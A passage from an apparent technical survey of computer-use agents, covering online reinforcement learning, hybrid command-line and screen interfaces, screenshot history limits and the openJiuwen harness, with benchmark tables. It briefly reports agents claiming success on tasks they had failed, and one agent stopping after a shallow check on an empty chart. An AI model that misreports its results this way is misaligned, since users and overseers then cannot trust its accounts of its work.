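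UI-Venus-1.5 uses the same kind of comparison but gives a smaller reward to successful attempts that take more steps than the shortest successful one. The model can therefore learn to take fewer steps even from a group in which every attempt succeeds. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if an agent fills in a long expense claim correctly and then forgets to submit it, the correct steps are penalized too. Training can separate useful actions from harmful ones only by comparing many attempts.

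To create thousands of tasks with reliable verifiers, the MAI-UI team had coding agents fill simulated phones and computers with consistent data, such as the emails, photos and calendar of a student preparing a paper. A language model invented tasks to fit the data, and the coding agents wrote the verifiers. The team tested each verifier on attempts by several models. This produced about 10,000 tasks, and up to 10,000 environments could run at once.

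### Results of training by acting

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage on AndroidWorld. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Parameters | After general GUI training | After rewards for single steps | After online training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 39.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 | 55.6 |
| 8 billion | 57.0 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| 30 billion | 67.1 | 68.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |

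Online training added 7.5 to 14.5 points, and at every size it added more than single-step rewards did. Some of this gain could come from extra training of any kind, but more single-step training probably wouldn't have had the same effect, since task success had already started to fall.

The main version of Qwen-UI-Agent has 27 billion parameters. It completed 82.1 percent of 117 phone tasks in MobileWorld, a simulated environment, compared with 70.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0 it completed 13.9 percent of the tasks, one task more than GPT-5.5, but its partial score was lower, at 40.0 percent compared with 49.5 percent. It therefore still fails most tasks that take several hundred steps.

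The MAI-UI team compared the agent's behavior on OSWorld before and after online training. The share of attempts in which the agent checked its work at least once rose by 14.7 percent, and the share of claimed successes that were really failures fell by 11.2 percent. The team doesn't report either starting figure, so it isn't clear how many false claims remain.

In one task, the agent had to add a chart to a file. Before online training, it ran a script that counted the charts, found one and stopped, although the chart was empty. After training, it reopened the file, noticed that another open copy of the program would overwrite the chart, closed that copy and confirmed that the data appeared.

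Stopping too early was among the most common problems in OSWorld 2.0, and it can affect an agent that reads text as easily as one that reads images. Online training seems to help. An earlier training stage, which targeted common mistakes in single actions, helped the agent stop repeating useless actions, raising its score on a test of such loops from 72.9 to 82.4 percent.

Training on real phones may also help with reading the screen. The MAI-UI team reviewed every failed run of an older model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on two sets of real-phone tasks:

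| Main problem | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Misread the screen | 24.7 |
| Couldn't find a function deep in an app | 19.5 |
| Pop-ups, blank pages and similar interruptions | 18.2 |
| Repeated actions that didn't work | 14.3 |
| Couldn't set a scroll wheel, slider or date picker | 9.1 |
| Forgot what it had already done | 6.5 |
| Other | 7.7 |

In a typical misreading, the agent took the grey hint in an empty text box for typed text and kept trying to delete it. An accessibility tree could prevent this mistake if it marked the text as a hint. The team blames most of these failures on a lack of practice with real phones, but it didn't test this by training the same model without real phones.

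Training by acting keeps the portability of screenshots because the verifiers read files and databases only during training. UGround similarly learned from HTML but didn't need it later. UI-Venus-1.5 works from screenshots alone. Qwen-UI-Agent can also run commands on a computer, and these made up 55.1 percent of its actions on OSWorld 2.0, so its desktop scores are weak evidence of what it could do with the screen alone.

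### CUA-Universe: building programs with two interfaces

Some jobs, such as renaming 200 files, take many clicks but only one command. A command can also set an exact value that is hard to reach by dragging a slider. With fewer actions to take, the agent has fewer chances to miss a target or forget an earlier step.

Many models have little practice in choosing between the screen and a command line. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, built training environments that offer both. Their system covers 16 desktop programs and works in three stages:

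1. **Preparing the program.** A coding agent installs the program in a virtual machine and sets up commands for it. It uses the program's own commands where they exist, adapts its scripting tools where they don't, and writes new commands if neither is enough. Commands and clicks act on the same project, and software refreshes the window after a command changes a file.
2. **Creating tasks.** Other agents explore the program, and a language model turns their actions into reusable operations, such as exporting a 3D scene. The system combines these operations into tasks on real files. A reviewing agent then opens the program to check that each task is possible.
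3. **Collecting examples.** The model Kimi K2.5 attempts the tasks with hints about which parts suit commands and which suit the screen. A judging model scores the attempts, and the system keeps those that score at least 0.75 out of 1.

On 320 tasks, the hints raised the share of attempts good enough to keep from 44 to 51 percent and cut the average number of steps from 26.7 to 22.8. The judge's acceptances were also reliable, since human reviewers agreed that 475 of 480 accepted attempts had fully succeeded.

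Shi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate 4,923 successful attempts. This was not online reinforcement learning, because the model didn't learn from its own attempts.

### What the command line added

The table shows results on 244 OSWorld tasks. Shi and colleagues left out tasks that involve several programs or the operating system itself.

| Model | Screen only (%) | Screen and commands (%) | Average steps, screen only | Average steps, screen and commands |
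|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 14.7 | 19.0 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7 | 59.0 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6 | 43.3 | 34.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 21.7 | 24.6 | 58.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 23.4 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 28.6 |

Access to commands raised the trained model's completion rate by 16.8 percentage points, or 41 tasks. The other models gained two to eight tasks, so commands help little if a model hasn't learned to use them or already does well without them. Training alone also helped little, raising the screen-only score by 1.7 points.

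Shi and colleagues report that commands reduced the number of steps by 57 percent. This figure covers only tasks that the trained model completed both with and without commands. Over all 244 tasks, the average number of steps fell by 28 percent. The comparison also slightly favors commands, because the agent that could use them received the location of the task's file.

Much of the gain depended on training with programs that were also in the test. Eight of the 16 training programs also appear in OSWorld. When Shi and colleagues trained the model only on the other eight, its success rate with commands rose by 3.2 points instead of about 16. A company with its own unusual software might therefore have to build commands and collect examples for it.

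### When to use commands and when to look

Commands help most when a task involves many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks that the researchers chose because they suited commands. Every agent that used commands beat every agent that used the screen. The average gap was about 30 points for simple repeated operations and about 52 points for tasks such as adding up or ranking many items. No screen agent completed more than 11 percent of the tasks that involved several apps. The researchers suspect that these agents lost information between apps because they saw only one screenshot at a time.

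*OpenComputer* (2026) compared command-line and screen-based control on a broader set of 343 desktop tasks that an agent could do either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 141 seconds with commands and 622 seconds with the screen, but it completed more tasks with the screen. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that results vary more with commands, because they depend on whether the commands expose the information the task requires.

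An agent still has to look at its work when appearance matters, though looking may not reveal every fault, such as the uneditable slides GPT-5.5 made in OSWorld 2.0. Looking also helps when a picture contains information that a command can't extract reliably. Qwen-UI-Agent once used text recognition to read a receipt and recorded a "Cash Out" as income. After online training, it opened the picture, recognized the payment as an expense and then checked the spreadsheet. The MAI-UI team describes this pattern as using commands to act and the screen to see.

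Adding a command line makes an agent less portable than one that relies only on screenshots. *HybridCUA* (2026) notes that programs without usable commands, or computers that restrict them, may require a different approach. An iPhone or a remote desktop may give the agent only a screen. The agent could still click, but Shi and colleagues' model would then perform at its screen-only level of 23.4 percent.

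### Too many screenshots

An agent that keeps every screenshot soon has a very long history. At WorkArena's average of about 726 tokens per screenshot, a task with 318 screenshots would end with about 231,000 tokens of images. If the model received the whole history at every step, it would process about 37 million image tokens in total. Keeping only the last three screenshots would reduce that to about 0.7 million. Storing earlier results can also reduce the computation, but old images can still cause mistakes because they show windows that have since changed.

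Most systems therefore drop old screenshots and keep the text. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) keeps up to 20 screenshots, along with the model's earlier reasoning and actions. When the number exceeds 20, software replaces the ten oldest with a short text marker. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that marks its clicks and drags on recent screenshots so that the model can see what it did. It leaves the newest screenshot unmarked.

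Agents seem to need only a few screenshots. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), the average score of one Qwen model rose from 76.9 with one screenshot to 84.9 with three, then fell to about 82.5 with four, five or ten. With a limit of five, a mixture of recent and older screenshots worked better than the five most recent. Text may help more than extra images. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) found that showing five screens instead of one added 1.1 points, while including written summaries of earlier steps added 2.8. Some WorkArena agents saved space in a similar way, by sending only what had changed on a page.

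### The openJiuwen harness

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its input and carries out its actions. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) describe a harness that helps an existing model keep track of a task. The harness is part of their openJiuwen project.

Before the main agent starts, another agent inspects the computer without changing anything. It looks at the files and programs that the task mentions and loads written advice about those programs. This advice serves a similar purpose to Mirage-1's stored skills. The agent then writes a briefing. It can end the run if it finds the task impossible, but it must give evidence, such as a missing file.

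During the task, the model always receives the instructions, the briefing and the text of its earlier steps, but only the last three screenshots. Three are enough to show the latest state of two windows when the agent moves between them. At the end of each input, software adds information that the screen doesn't show:

- how many actions the agent has left
- the briefing again, because models can overlook text in the middle of a long input
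- a reminder to save after six edits to a window
- a reminder to act after looking at the screen eight times in a row

If the same action fails three times with the same error, the software suggests another approach. After six failures, it blocks the action. These limits wouldn't stop an agent from repeatedly clicking a cookie notice that covers the Submit button, because the software counts a click as successful if it reaches the right window. The agent would have to notice the problem in the screenshot of the window taken after each click. When work is saved to a file, the agent can also read the file from disk to check the result.

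### Results with the same model

On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5 percent with this harness and 83.4 percent with Anthropic's own agent. The 10.1-point gain came from the software around the model.

Better memory explains only part of that gain. The openJiuwen agent could also run shell commands and read files directly, neither of which counted toward its limit of 100 actions. Anthropic's agent had no special commands for running code. The gain was 20.8 points on operating-system tasks, where commands are especially useful, but only 0.1 points in the Chrome browser. Yu and colleagues also wrote roughly two dozen general rules for the agent, mostly in response to failures they had seen.

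They then removed parts of the harness and ran the reduced version on the task types where they expected the largest effect. The scores include partial credit.

| Part removed | Number of tasks | Full harness | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection before starting | 50 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Reminders and repeated briefing, with one screenshot kept | 93 | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| Reminders and repeated briefing, with all screenshots kept | 93 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
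| Checks after each action | 49 | 49.0 | 47.0 |

Managing context had the largest effect on tasks that involve several programs. The score fell by 5 to 6 points whether the agent kept one screenshot or all of them. Because Yu and colleagues removed the reminders in both tests, it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the number of screenshots. They ran each version once, so a difference of one or two tasks could be chance.

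The inspection helped mainly by supplying written advice. Without it, the agent still recognized all 14 impossible tasks but wrongly rejected one that was possible. It failed two others because it didn't know the intended meaning of an instruction, such as which folder "the current directory" referred to.

The main benefit of the checks after each action was lower cost. Without them, the agent failed two tasks it had otherwise completed, but neither failure was due to a missing check. In the image editor GIMP, removing the checks led the agent to ask to see the screen 195 times instead of 61, which raised the estimated cost by 57 percent.

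Yu and colleagues designed the harness for long tasks but tested it on fairly short ones. The full agent averaged about 12 clicks or other interface actions per attempted task in GIMP and about 20 in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. They haven't shown that the method works over several hundred steps.

Longer tasks could expose a weakness that does come from relying on screenshots. In OSWorld 2.0's expense claim, the agent needed details from receipts long after it had opened them. This harness would keep a receipt's text for the rest of the task if the agent read it as a file. If the agent saw the receipt only on the screen, the harness would soon drop the screenshot, leaving only what the agent had written down. An agent that reads web pages as text would have the same problem if its software deleted old pages.

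Keeping instructions, limiting screenshots and counting actions would work on any device with a screen. Reading saved files and running commands require access to the computer, so an agent on a locked-down phone could not use those checks.
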